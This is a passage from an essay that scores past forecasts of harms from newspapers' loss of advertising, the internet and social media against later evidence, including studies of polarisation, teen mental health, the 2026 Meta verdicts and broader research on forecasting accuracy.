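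Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu compared newspapers that relied heavily on classified advertising with those that did not, before and after Craigslist reached their area. The dependent papers had to cut their classified rates by about a fifth more than the others. Seamans and Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, so much of what newspapers lost went to people selling cars and renting out flats.

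Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin used the same kind of comparison to study the effect on news coverage. After Craigslist arrived, papers that depended more on classified ads cut newsroom staff, especially editors who covered politics, and printed less about politics. Voters in those places then became less likely to split their votes between parties. Television had also reduced what people knew about local politics, but Craigslist did its damage by taking advertising from newspapers, so it affected even readers who never used the site.

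Forecasters had predicted that newspapers would be in trouble, though usually for reasons other than the loss of classified advertising. The novelist Michael Crichton was thinking about readers when he asked in Wired in 1993 how a newspaper could compete with software that assembled a front page to suit each of them. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had identified the newspapers' financial weakness in 1964. In *Understanding Media*, he called classified advertisements the bedrock of the press and wrote that if people found an easier source for that sort of information, "the press will fold". He was right about the mechanism thirty years before the public web, although many papers survived.

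### Filtered news

Negroponte looked forward to a personal newspaper, but others worried about it. In 1995 the communication researchers Jan Fernback and Brad Thompson argued that online communities of interest would be as narrow as the existing political factions. In *Republic.com* (2001) the law professor Cass Sunstein warned that people who chose all their own news would hear only opinions like their own and become more extreme.

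Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used American data from 2009 to measure how far conservatives and liberals visited different news sites. For each site they calculated the share of visitors who were conservative, excluding self-described moderates. They then averaged that share over the sites each person visited, which gave 60.6% for the average conservative and 53.1% for the average liberal. The difference, 7.5 points, is the isolation index, which would be zero if both groups read the same sites and 100 if they never shared one. The online index was higher than for broadcast television or local papers, but lower than the 10.4 points for national newspapers. Segregation was higher still among neighbours, colleagues and relatives.

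Even with low segregation, the internet could have made people angrier. Using differences in state laws that affected the cost of laying broadband cables, Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar found that wider broadband availability led people to read more partisan news and made them more hostile to the other party. But Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that polarisation between 1996 and 2016 grew most among older Americans, who used the internet least. Both findings could be true if broadband contributed a little to a trend that mostly had other causes. The 32% of respondents who expected filtering in 2004 may have been right about many individuals but wrong about "most people".

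### One list of harms, two scores

The table gives each of eight harms two scores, one counting only the 244 predictions in the 2002 study and the other counting predictions from any source. It leaves out echo chambers because researchers dispute whether that harm occurred. The entry on the postal service draws on a 1982 report in which the Office of Technology Assessment warned that electronic mail would eventually reduce letter volume and the number of postal jobs.

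| Harm | In the 244 predictions | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Hit: several, 1992–95 | Hit: Licklider and Taylor, 1968 |
| Companies collecting personal data | Hit: the lawyer Stewart Baker, 1994, on what people "reveal willingly" | Hit: Tydeman and colleagues, 1982 |
| Spam | Hit: Guy, 1994 | Hit: Guy, 1994 |
| Newspapers losing advertising | Partial hit: Crichton, 1993, on readers only | Hit: McLuhan, 1964 |
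| Viruses and fraud | Miss: only a vague remark about "anonymous mischief" | Hit: Rheingold, 1993; Schmidt, 1995 |
| Crash in internet shares | Miss: too vague | Hit, but late: Perkins and Perkins, 1999 |
| Fewer letters and postal jobs | Miss | Hit, in a specialist report: Office of Technology Assessment, 1982 |
| Intrusive and deceptive advertising | Miss | Partial hit: Hall, 1995, on manipulation |

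Recall is 38% in the narrow sample, or 50% counting the partial hit. In the wide sample it is 88%, or 100% counting the partial hit. The narrow figure is close to the 29% for radio and for television, and it comes from the forecasts that an ordinary newspaper or magazine reader was most likely to see. An engineer, two editors and a congressional office had described most of the harms that the press predictions missed.

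A wider search also turns up more false alarms, of which those from Metcalfe, Brand and Rutkowski are only three memorable examples. No one appears to have graded all 4,000 predictions in Elon's database, so the share of warnings in the wider sample that proved correct is unknown. A government that had read every warning in 1995 would still have had to guess which ones to act on.

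## Social media, 2004 to 2026: predictions and what followed

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address in September 2006. Twitter started in 2006 and Instagram in 2010. Facebook had nearly 500 million users by July 2010, according to Pew Research Center's *Tech experts reflect on social media boom* (2010), and two billion by 2017. Forecasters had much less time to think about social media than about television, but they could draw on experience with the internet. The Pew Research Center and Elon University repeatedly asked many of the same people what they expected.

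### Two surveys, four years apart

In *The future of social relations*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) asked 895 people to choose between two statements about 2020. In one, the respondent looks back on "my personal friendships, marriage and other relationships" and sees that the internet has mostly been a positive force; in the other, it has mostly been a negative one. Respondents chose the positive statement by 85% to 14%.

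Between November 2013 and January 2014, the Pew Research Center and Elon University instead asked an open question about what the internet's most significant effects, "good and/or bad", would be by 2025. Pew reports that it invited more than 12,000 people and that 1,867 answered this question. Most of them easily named downsides, whereas Pew recalled that the vast majority in 2004 had been mainly optimistic. Pew concluded that analysts had become more aware of the threats.

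That contrast is too sharp, because in 2004 respondents agreed slightly more often with the harms Pew suggested than with the benefits. The questions also differed, since the 2010 survey forced a choice and the 2014 one invited respondents to mention negative effects. According to Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014), most respondents still expected mainly positive results.

Neither sample represents experts in general. The organisers built their list from people who had published predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995, then added others with a stake in it. Answering was voluntary. In 2010 they also recruited through Facebook and Twitter, which favours people who liked those sites. Anderson and Rainie said that the percentages recorded current attitudes and were not a forecast, so scoring the 85% as a failed prediction would be unfair.

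### Good for me, bad for us

Everyone in the 85% could have been right about their own friendships while social media did serious damage, because much of the damage falls on other people. A retired engineer who finds his old classmates on Facebook benefits, and so do they, but none of them would notice if people used the same site to organise an attack on a refugee hostel. One anonymous respondent to Elon University's *The 2010 Survey* predicted that personal relations would improve but that relations between individuals and society might become "troublesome".

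Even the users may be worse off as a group. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists asked more than a thousand American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average, the students asked for $59 but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. TikTok was worth having when the alternative was to be the only one missing, but on average the students would have preferred a campus without it.

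### Did experts foresee harms only after meeting them?

The change between the surveys suggests that they did. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began in June 2013, five months before the second survey opened, and several answers mention the National Security Agency. In the 2010 survey, Zeynep Tufekci wrote that suburbs had locked people into houses and that the internet "opens a door from the house into a potentially shared place". In 2025 she argued that new technologies destabilise societies during the transition.

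Some respondents, however, predicted harms well in advance. In 2010 Axel Bruns, an Australian media scholar, warned of the abuse of social media for "populist and disruptive agendas", fake grassroots campaigns, and criminals and the police exploiting personal information. He thought the sites had so far resisted these abuses. Benjamin Ben-Baruch, a sociologist, expected new variations of depression among people with large networks and few good relationships. In the 2014 report a security architect predicted dirty tricks on social media in election campaigns. Two years later a Russian company posted material that, by Facebook's estimate, reached up to 126 million Americans.

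In 2010, one anonymous respondent closely described a transitional harm, predicting that the internet would make affairs easier for everyone and that adjusting would involve "significant negatives for millions, before a new equilibrium state is negotiated".

Experience therefore explains why more people expected harm in 2014, but not the earliest warnings, which came from a minority and were often anonymous. Pew remarked that many people who wrote about bad behaviour online evidently did not want public credit for their doubts. Among the named respondents, Tim Bray, a veteran software developer, expected conspiracy theories to recede "to dark corners". Pew published selected answers and did not count how many people gave each warning.

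Some of the warnings were wrong. Daniel Weiss of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family predicted in 2010 that relationships would disintegrate until people formed enclaves resembling Amish communities. In 2014 the publisher Llewellyn Kriel expected cyberterrorism to become commonplace.

### Warnings that went unheeded

In *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the belief that the internet naturally favours the oppressed. He argued that authoritarian governments would use social networks to identify dissidents, spread propaganda and keep citizens amused. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova later found evidence for both views in Russia. To estimate the effects of VK, the country's largest social network, they used the fact that it spread first to the home towns of its founder's fellow students. In cities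 where VK use was 10% higher, 19% more people joined the protests of December 2011. VK use also raised support for the government.

Pessimists misjudged the protests too. In 2010 Malcolm Gladwell argued in The New Yorker that online ties were too weak for dangerous activism, and the Arab uprisings began within months. In a Social Science Research Council conversation with Karpf and Miller, the communication scholar Sarah Jackson says the uprisings undermined Gladwell's case, but that Western commentators who then credited the internet ignored decades of local organising.

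Jackson mainly argues that people did warn about the platforms, but nobody with influence listened. Feminists, especially women of colour, were writing about trolling and fake accounts on Twitter at least five years before the conversation. Karpf adds that people who raised such questions were "either ignored or actively ridiculed".

Neither of them lists the warnings, but at least one is well documented. In June 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett noticed that strangers were posing as Black feminists on Twitter to make them look absurd. Hudson and Crockett exposed the accounts under the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing. The Russian operation of 2016 used the same trick, and in 2019 a Senate committee found that it had targeted Black Americans more than any other group.

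Jackson's argument is strong evidence that these harms were foreseeable, but weaker evidence that the women forecast them, since they were mostly reporting abuse they were already suffering. A futurist who had asked these women would still have made much better predictions than one who asked the founders.

Politicians had warned earlier about dangers to children. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill requiring subsidised schools and libraries to keep children off social networks, because members feared sexual predators. The Senate never passed it. A task force led by researchers at Harvard reported at the end of 2008 that the popular picture of predators was misleading and that children faced bullying far more often.

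### What Facebook did to students

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could use the staggered roll-out design that others had applied to television. They matched the opening dates to about 430,000 responses to student health surveys. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effect was larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus, and the researchers concluded that comparison was the cause.

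In an experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three co-authors (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, and their opinions on political issues became less polarised.

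A much larger team, working with Facebook's owner, Meta, repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. Some left the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group left for only one. Leaving for longer improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, but did not measurably change polarisation.

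These experiments measure what happens when one person leaves and everybody else stays, so they may understate the effect of a whole school or country leaving. The college study comes closer to measuring that effect, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, but it covers an early version that had no Like button and that students used on computers.

### Hate crime and Myanmar

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party. They had no official figures for local Facebook use, so they estimated it partly from how many people in each municipality followed Nutella's page. When posts about refugees increased, attacks rose more in places with heavy Facebook use.

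Such places might differ in other ways, but the link disappeared during internet and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain unless the posts themselves mattered. Müller and Schwarz also studied the United States, where, after Donald Trump began his first campaign, anti-Muslim hate crimes increased most in counties that used Twitter heavily. The increase was roughly a third larger in counties where Twitter use was one standard deviation above average. Both studies show that social media helped turn hatred into violence, but not that it created the hatred.

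The worst case was Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh from August 2017. A UN fact-finding mission estimated that at least 10,000 people died. Its chairman said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", and the mission's report that year described Facebook's response to hate speech as slow and ineffective. The mission relied on interviews and documents and had no comparison group, so it judged social media's role without measuring it.

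In July 2014 a false rumour on Facebook set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Early in 2015 the company had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, told Reuters that he visited Facebook's headquarters that May and warned the company, comparing its role in Myanmar to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide. Facebook conceded in November 2018 that it had not done enough.

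### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused a collapse in teenagers' mental health in the early 2010s. His best evidence is the timing. In US government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 23% in 2019. The share of boys also doubled, from a lower level. Emergency visits for self-harm by girls aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2009 and 2015, and several other rich countries saw similar rises.

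Sceptics answer that many other things changed in those years, including how often American doctors screened girls for depression. They also say that the link between individual children's use and their health is weak. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Some researchers also see the concern as a repeat of earlier scares about radio and television.

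Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge reply that Orben and Przybylski lumped television and games together with social media, and boys together with girls. For girls' social media use alone, Haidt and Twenge put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would account for 2% to 4% of the variation.

The two sides mostly disagree about the size of the effect, which the college study can be used to estimate roughly. Suppose girls' depression scores follow a bell curve and 12% of girls are over the threshold for major depression. If social media shifted the whole curve by 0.085 standard deviations, about 14% would be over it. That would mean more than 200,000 additional depressed American girls, a serious harm, but it would account for only two points of an eleven-point rise. Explaining the whole rise would take a shift five times as large. Nobody has yet measured an effect of that size, though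 Haidt can fairly say that Instagram on a phone at 13 may be much worse than Facebook on a computer at 19.

### Juries and settlements

On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, which owns Instagram, under a state law against deceptive business practices. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that Meta's executives "disregarded warnings from their own employees" (JURIST, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026). There is evidence for this. Newspapers reported in 2021 that 32% of teenage girls had told the company's researchers that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. That year Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about a survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

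The day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman who had used their services compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Meta must pay 70% of that sum. Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that jurors found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". It appealed in July, after the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

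A jury in such a case decides whether a product probably contributed to one person's illness, so its verdict does little to settle the argument between Haidt and his critics. But the verdict is evidence about what the companies could have known.

New Mexico's judge added $567 million in August for prevention, screening and other services, bringing the total to $942 million, according to Fortune (2026). But he said he could not order Meta to change its algorithm or its endless scrolling. News From The States reports that he cited the First Amendment and Section 230, part of a 1996 law, which shields websites from liability for what their users publish. He also said a 1998 law on children's data prevented him from ordering stricter age checks. Congress passed the 1996 and 1998 laws before social media existed, so they are a good example of Ogburn's cultural lag.

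On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every other state for up to $18 billion. It must limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined unless a parent agrees otherwise, and it must stop sending them notifications during school hours (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026). Under the main agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion, Meta owes $12.19 billion over ten years, and the rest only if other platforms accept similar terms (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026). Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. In October New Mexico won a further $25 billion from Meta, this time for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

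### Age limits

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That count is weak evidence about children's health, since one child may have several accounts or open a new one. UNICEF warned that bans could push children towards less regulated sites.

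The Australian regulator planned to work with Stanford University researchers to follow more than 4,000 children and their parents for at least two years. They will have trouble separating the law's effect from other changes in those years, because it took effect nationwide on one day. Other governments may provide the missing comparison if they adopt limits in different years. Denmark announced in November 2025 that it would set an age limit of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for the same limit in January 2026.

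### The score for social media

The table lists eight harms and two false alarms. Five of the eight harms are clear hits, so recall is 63%, or 88% with partial hits. Without young people's depression, whose cause is disputed, recall is 71%, or 86% with partial hits. Precision is 71%, or 78% with partial hits. The score excludes polarisation because the deactivation experiments gave conflicting results.

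Recall is about twice that for radio or television, but the table counts a single survey respondent's remark as a forecast. The wide sample of internet predictions, which had a recall of 88%, is a fairer comparison. Only three of the seven warnings first appeared before the harm had begun, and all three date from 1995 or earlier, when people were writing about computer networks in general. The clear miss was the harm to moderators, whom platforms hired to look at violent and abusive posts all day. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

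The optimists were mostly right about private benefits, since people did keep in touch with distant friends and relatives, but they predicted public benefits poorly. Besides Bray's prediction about conspiracy theories, a Lithuanian defence adviser wrote in 2014 that the internet would reduce fundamentalism.

| Harm | Early warning | Had it begun? | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of personal data | Tydeman and colleagues, 1982; Hall, 1995 | No | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users | Hit |
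| Fake accounts and manufactured opinion | Grossman, 1995; Bruns, 2010 | No | Russian campaign in the 2016 US election | Hit |
| Hate crime | Fitzpatrick, 1995 | No | Attacks on refugees in Germany, 2015–17 | Hit |
| Harassment, especially of women | Women who were its targets, by 2014 | Yes | 41% of American adults reported online harassment in a 2020 Pew survey | Hit |
| Sexual exploitation of children | House of Representatives, 2006 | Yes | New Mexico verdict, 2026 | Hit |
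| Incitement to mass violence | Madden, 2015 | Yes, in 2014 | Myanmar, 2017 | Partial hit: he warned the company privately |
| Depression among young people | Ben-Baruch, 2010 | Yes, but unmeasured | Worse mental health at colleges that got Facebook; effect on teenagers disputed | Partial hit: he blamed shallow friendships, not comparison |
| Trauma among moderators | No known forecast | – | Facebook settlement, 2020 | Miss |
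| Relationships disintegrating until people retreat to enclaves | Weiss, 2010 | – | Did not happen | False alarm |
| Commonplace cyberterrorism | Kriel, 2014 | – | Crime grew, but terrorism of this kind stayed rare | False alarm |

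## Hits, misses and false alarms across many forecasts

The tables for radio, television, the internet and social media list thirty harms, which is too few to show how well forecasters do in general. Several researchers have graded much larger collections of old predictions. Most of them started with the predictions and checked which came true, so they measured precision. To measure recall, they would have had to start with what happened and look for a forecast of each event. That takes far longer, and the large studies did not include such a search.

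### Devices and their effects

Wise compared American predictions from 1890 to 1940 with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. He also found that people predicted effects less accurately than devices, which is the most direct evidence for the weaker claim.

The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* reports how Wise's results varied across the 18 fields into which he sorted the predictions he could judge. In the median field 45% were right, and half of the fields fell between 38% and 51%. Housing did worst, with 18% of 22 predictions right, and new materials did best, with 78% of 18. These extremes rest on few predictions. If Wise had marked two more housing predictions right, that field would have risen to 27%.

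General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. Book and Frontani cite another study in which high school seniors were as good as industry experts and academics at anticipating the success of new technologies.

Wise's comparison combines harmful and beneficial effects, so it cannot show that forecasters are especially prone to missing harms, and it leaves the strong claim untested. It also does not show whether forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic. A forecaster who said that cars would end congestion and one who said that they would end marriage would both count as having failed to predict an effect.

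Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives figures that allow a similar comparison. Karnofsky, who was co-head of Open Philanthropy in 2022, asked a small firm called Arb Research to grade the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their stories. It recorded whether each prediction concerned what a technology could do or how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column is the total minus the technology predictions.

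| Writer | Right about technology | Right about the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three did worse on the economy and culture. Those predictions may have been harder to make, and three writers are not a random sample of futurists, but Wise found a similar gap. The gap also fits what the writers chose to describe. In 1964 Clarke correctly predicted that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth and run a business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. He described only the convenience in that passage, whereas Tydeman and his colleagues also considered working hours.

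### Why computers are the easiest to forecast

Kahn and Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to a baffling one. About 45% of the innovations had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The share was about 80% in computers and communication, and no more than half in each of the other eight fields.

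In Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges were most impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. If Kahn and Wiener were at least 90% sure of each forecast on their list, they were far more overconfident than untrained people in laboratory tests, who are right 70% to 80% of the time on fairly hard questions when they say they are 90% sure.

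Albright attributes the success of the computer forecasts to the fact that computers' capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and their costs were falling. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, a forecaster who extends the trend for twenty years will expect it to fall to about a thousandth, and needs no special insight to predict that every business will own a computer. Forecasters had no such trend to extend for hibernation. The effects of computers don't follow such a trend either. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best predictions on the list, and the judges could mark it correct without knowing how that use had affected typists.

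Military forecasts show the same pattern. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts to be 76% accurate on average. Accuracy was higher for sensors, command systems and electronic warfare (87%) than for weapons, armour and vehicles (65%).

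These figures are high partly because the test was easy to pass. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, anyone in any advanced country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They deliberately excluded forecasts about how armies would fight, although they thought many of those were remarkably good. One of the 81 statements is that swarms of armed drones will be able to destroy numerous ground targets. The judges could count it as true once somebody had such a swarm, without considering what the drones would do to civilians.

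Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter test. They looked at forecasts that gave a year for an event, and allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2000 for an event in 2020 passed if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did. Of the nine forecast characteristics they tested, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but Fye et al. could not explain why from their data.

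They also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Anyone preparing for a transitional harm needs to know both. A legislature that expects a new kind of fraud but doesn't know when it will arrive will probably pass a law only after people have lost money.

| Study | Forecasts | Share right | What counted as right |
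|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | 45% in the median field | The prediction had come true |
| Albright | 100 made in 1967 for 2000 | About 45% | Eight judges rated it a good prediction on average |
| Fye et al. | Dated forecasts of events | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | The event happened close to the predicted year |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 made in the 1990s for 2020 | 76% | Somebody had the system by 2020 |
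| Karnofsky | 389 by three writers, at least 30 years ahead | 44% | Arb marked it right; near misses left out |

None of these percentages measures what forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this about their own study, and say that failing to predict a technology that later appears is "just as serious" as predicting one that doesn't. The strong claim is about misses, so the large studies neither confirm nor refute it.

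Forecasters have predicted devices most successfully in communications, the field that includes radio, television, the internet and social media. Yet they clearly foresaw fewer than half the harms of radio and television, and the American press of the early 1990s did little better with the internet. Poor foresight about machines in general cannot explain why so many of these harms were missed.

### What made a good telephone forecast

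Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, collected 186 predictions about the telephone that spanned 65 years. His 1983 assessment used the four types that Book and Frontani later borrowed for the internet. In the telephone's early decades, people predicted uses, such as listening to concerts, and changes in society, such as a fall in crime.

The prediction about concerts was sensible. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a telephone newspaper that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, who could listen to news, stock prices, parliamentary reports and evening concerts. Radio later did the same job better. The hope about crime was weaker. It came from journalists and reformers, and neither the people who built the telephone system nor experts on policing shared it.

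Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Alexander Graham Bell to the patent, understood the telephone as well as anyone, but wrote in 1875 that it had no commercial value at present. William Orton, the president of Western Union, was an expert on the market for messages, but is said to have turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 because he thought the telephone was a toy. Bell, who understood both, wrote to his British backers in 1878 about a network that would reach houses and shops like gas and water pipes, with a central office to connect the lines. But Bell was also selling telephones, and we remember him partly because his company won.

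Pool's advice is more useful for predicting uses than harms. A forecaster who studies a market learns who will buy a device and what they will pay for, but learns much less about people who are not customers, such as the village singers whose audiences stayed home to watch television. Demand can be a misleading guide to harm even among customers, since Brinkley's listeners were eager to buy his remedies.

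Pool also noticed that visionary predictions about the telephone stopped once it had reached a significant share of American homes. The television quiz frauds happened when television had spread about as widely. If forecasters lose interest in a device when it becomes ordinary, they stop just when they could learn from the people using it.

He sympathised with forecasters who got things wrong because, he wrote, "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". Historians and social scientists had written little of substance about the telephone's effects, so anyone who wanted to calculate recall for the telephone would struggle even to list its harms.

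### Generous and strict graders

Karnofsky concluded that the three science fiction writers had done "fine". Asimov impressed him, Heinlein did not, and he placed Clarke somewhere between them. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because they think futurists are always wrong. He also acknowledged that there is no benchmark for how accurate such predictions should be, so "fine" depends on his judgement of how difficult they were.

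A software engineer's blog review of professional futurists was much harsher. The engineer started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Patrick Dixon, the most accurate of those with gradable predictions, was right 10% of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time in the first half of one book. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% on a list of predictions that an associate had scored at 86%.

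Karnofsky graded people who were famous for their fiction, while the engineer graded people who were famous for their predictions, and who may have won that fame more by being bold than by being accurate. Karnofsky also dropped ambiguous predictions and near misses. Counting all of them as wrong would lower the three writers' combined score from 44% to 37%. The engineer counted near misses as wrong, and refused to grade statements that something "may well" happen, because no event could prove them false. Arb had marked some such statements as right.

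One of Dixon's predictions could count as a hit or a miss, depending on how strictly it is graded. In 1998 he saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that by 2005 people would have a large number of them at home. He was right that prices would fall, but people bought mobile phones instead.

H. G. Wells's forecasts present the same problem. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, found about 80% of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Wells correctly expected the New York area to become enormous, but his forecast of 40 million people was about twice the number it reached.

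Forecasts of harm arguably deserve some credit even when their dates are somewhat off. A company that heard in 1995 that a major computer virus would strike in 1998 would have been wise to back up its files, although ILOVEYOU came in 2000. This reasoning doesn't justify crediting vague forecasts, because nobody can prepare for a harm that the forecaster has not described.

The engineer also noticed that almost all the futurists on the list described only the benefits of new technology. Several predicted that computers would let factories and shops hold almost no stock and receive goods as needed. None mentioned that such a system would be fragile, and shortages hurt many industries after the pandemic began in 2020. This is the closest any of the large reviews comes to supporting the strong claim, but the engineer was giving an impression and did not count harms.

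The engineer thought pessimists were no more accurate. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by stating that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did kill people in that decade, but not on that scale.

### A century of alarms about children

Fears about new media's effects on children are a natural place to look for false alarms, because every generation has had them. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to chronic alcoholics. The heaviest consumers were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health. But a survey like this cannot show whether crime dramas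 made children anxious or anxious children sought them out.

Others had raised the alarm earlier. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She also wrote that, within recent memory, parents had felt equally helpless about films, cars, the telephone, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks.

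Comic books became a concern after radio. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in 1954 that they contributed to many children's maladjustment, and senators investigating juvenile delinquency considered his claim. Publishers adopted a strict code that year, and new legal restrictions followed. Adolescent aggression remained a problem. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers and showed that he had altered and exaggerated some of his evidence.

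Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become worried about a new technology. Politicians win credit by sharing the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start over. Before they have useful results, a newer technology arrives and everybody moves on.

The third stage helps explain why the alarms are so imprecise. Researchers typically begin by asking how a medium affects children in general, then discover that the answer depends on the child and the programme. The Payne Fund studies of cinema had found this by 1933, and Herta Herzog's work on radio had by 1941. Each time, according to Orben, researchers studying the next medium went back to asking about children in general.

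The table scores the five alarms that Orben traces from radio to social media.

| Alarm | What researchers have found since | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radio crime dramas make children addicted and nervous: Preston, 1941 | No good test of radio's effect; the worry faded | Probable false alarm |
| Comic books cause delinquency: Wertham, 1954 | Aggression persisted after the restrictions; Wertham's evidence was unreliable | False alarm |
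| Television violence makes the young violent: a US government task force, 1969 | Studies conflict | Disputed |
| Video games make children aggressive: Bushman and Anderson, 2002 | Researchers remain divided | Disputed |
| Social media makes teenagers depressed: Twenge, 2018 | Some harm to college students; size of the effect on teenagers disputed | Partial hit |

None of the five is a clear hit, so precision is zero on a strict count. It rises to 20% with the partial hit, and to 60% if both disputed alarms also turn out to be right. Precision was 50% for warnings about television as a whole and 71% for warnings about social media. But Orben chose the five cases because they illustrate a cycle of panic, and she is a party to the dispute over teenagers, so another author might have picked a list with a better record.

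A worry can also fade without anyone having disproved it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. People in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries complained that the young read novels. People in the early twentieth century complained that radio kept the young from reading, and people now complain that the young don't read enough. Parents may have stopped fearing radio simply because they had grown up with it.

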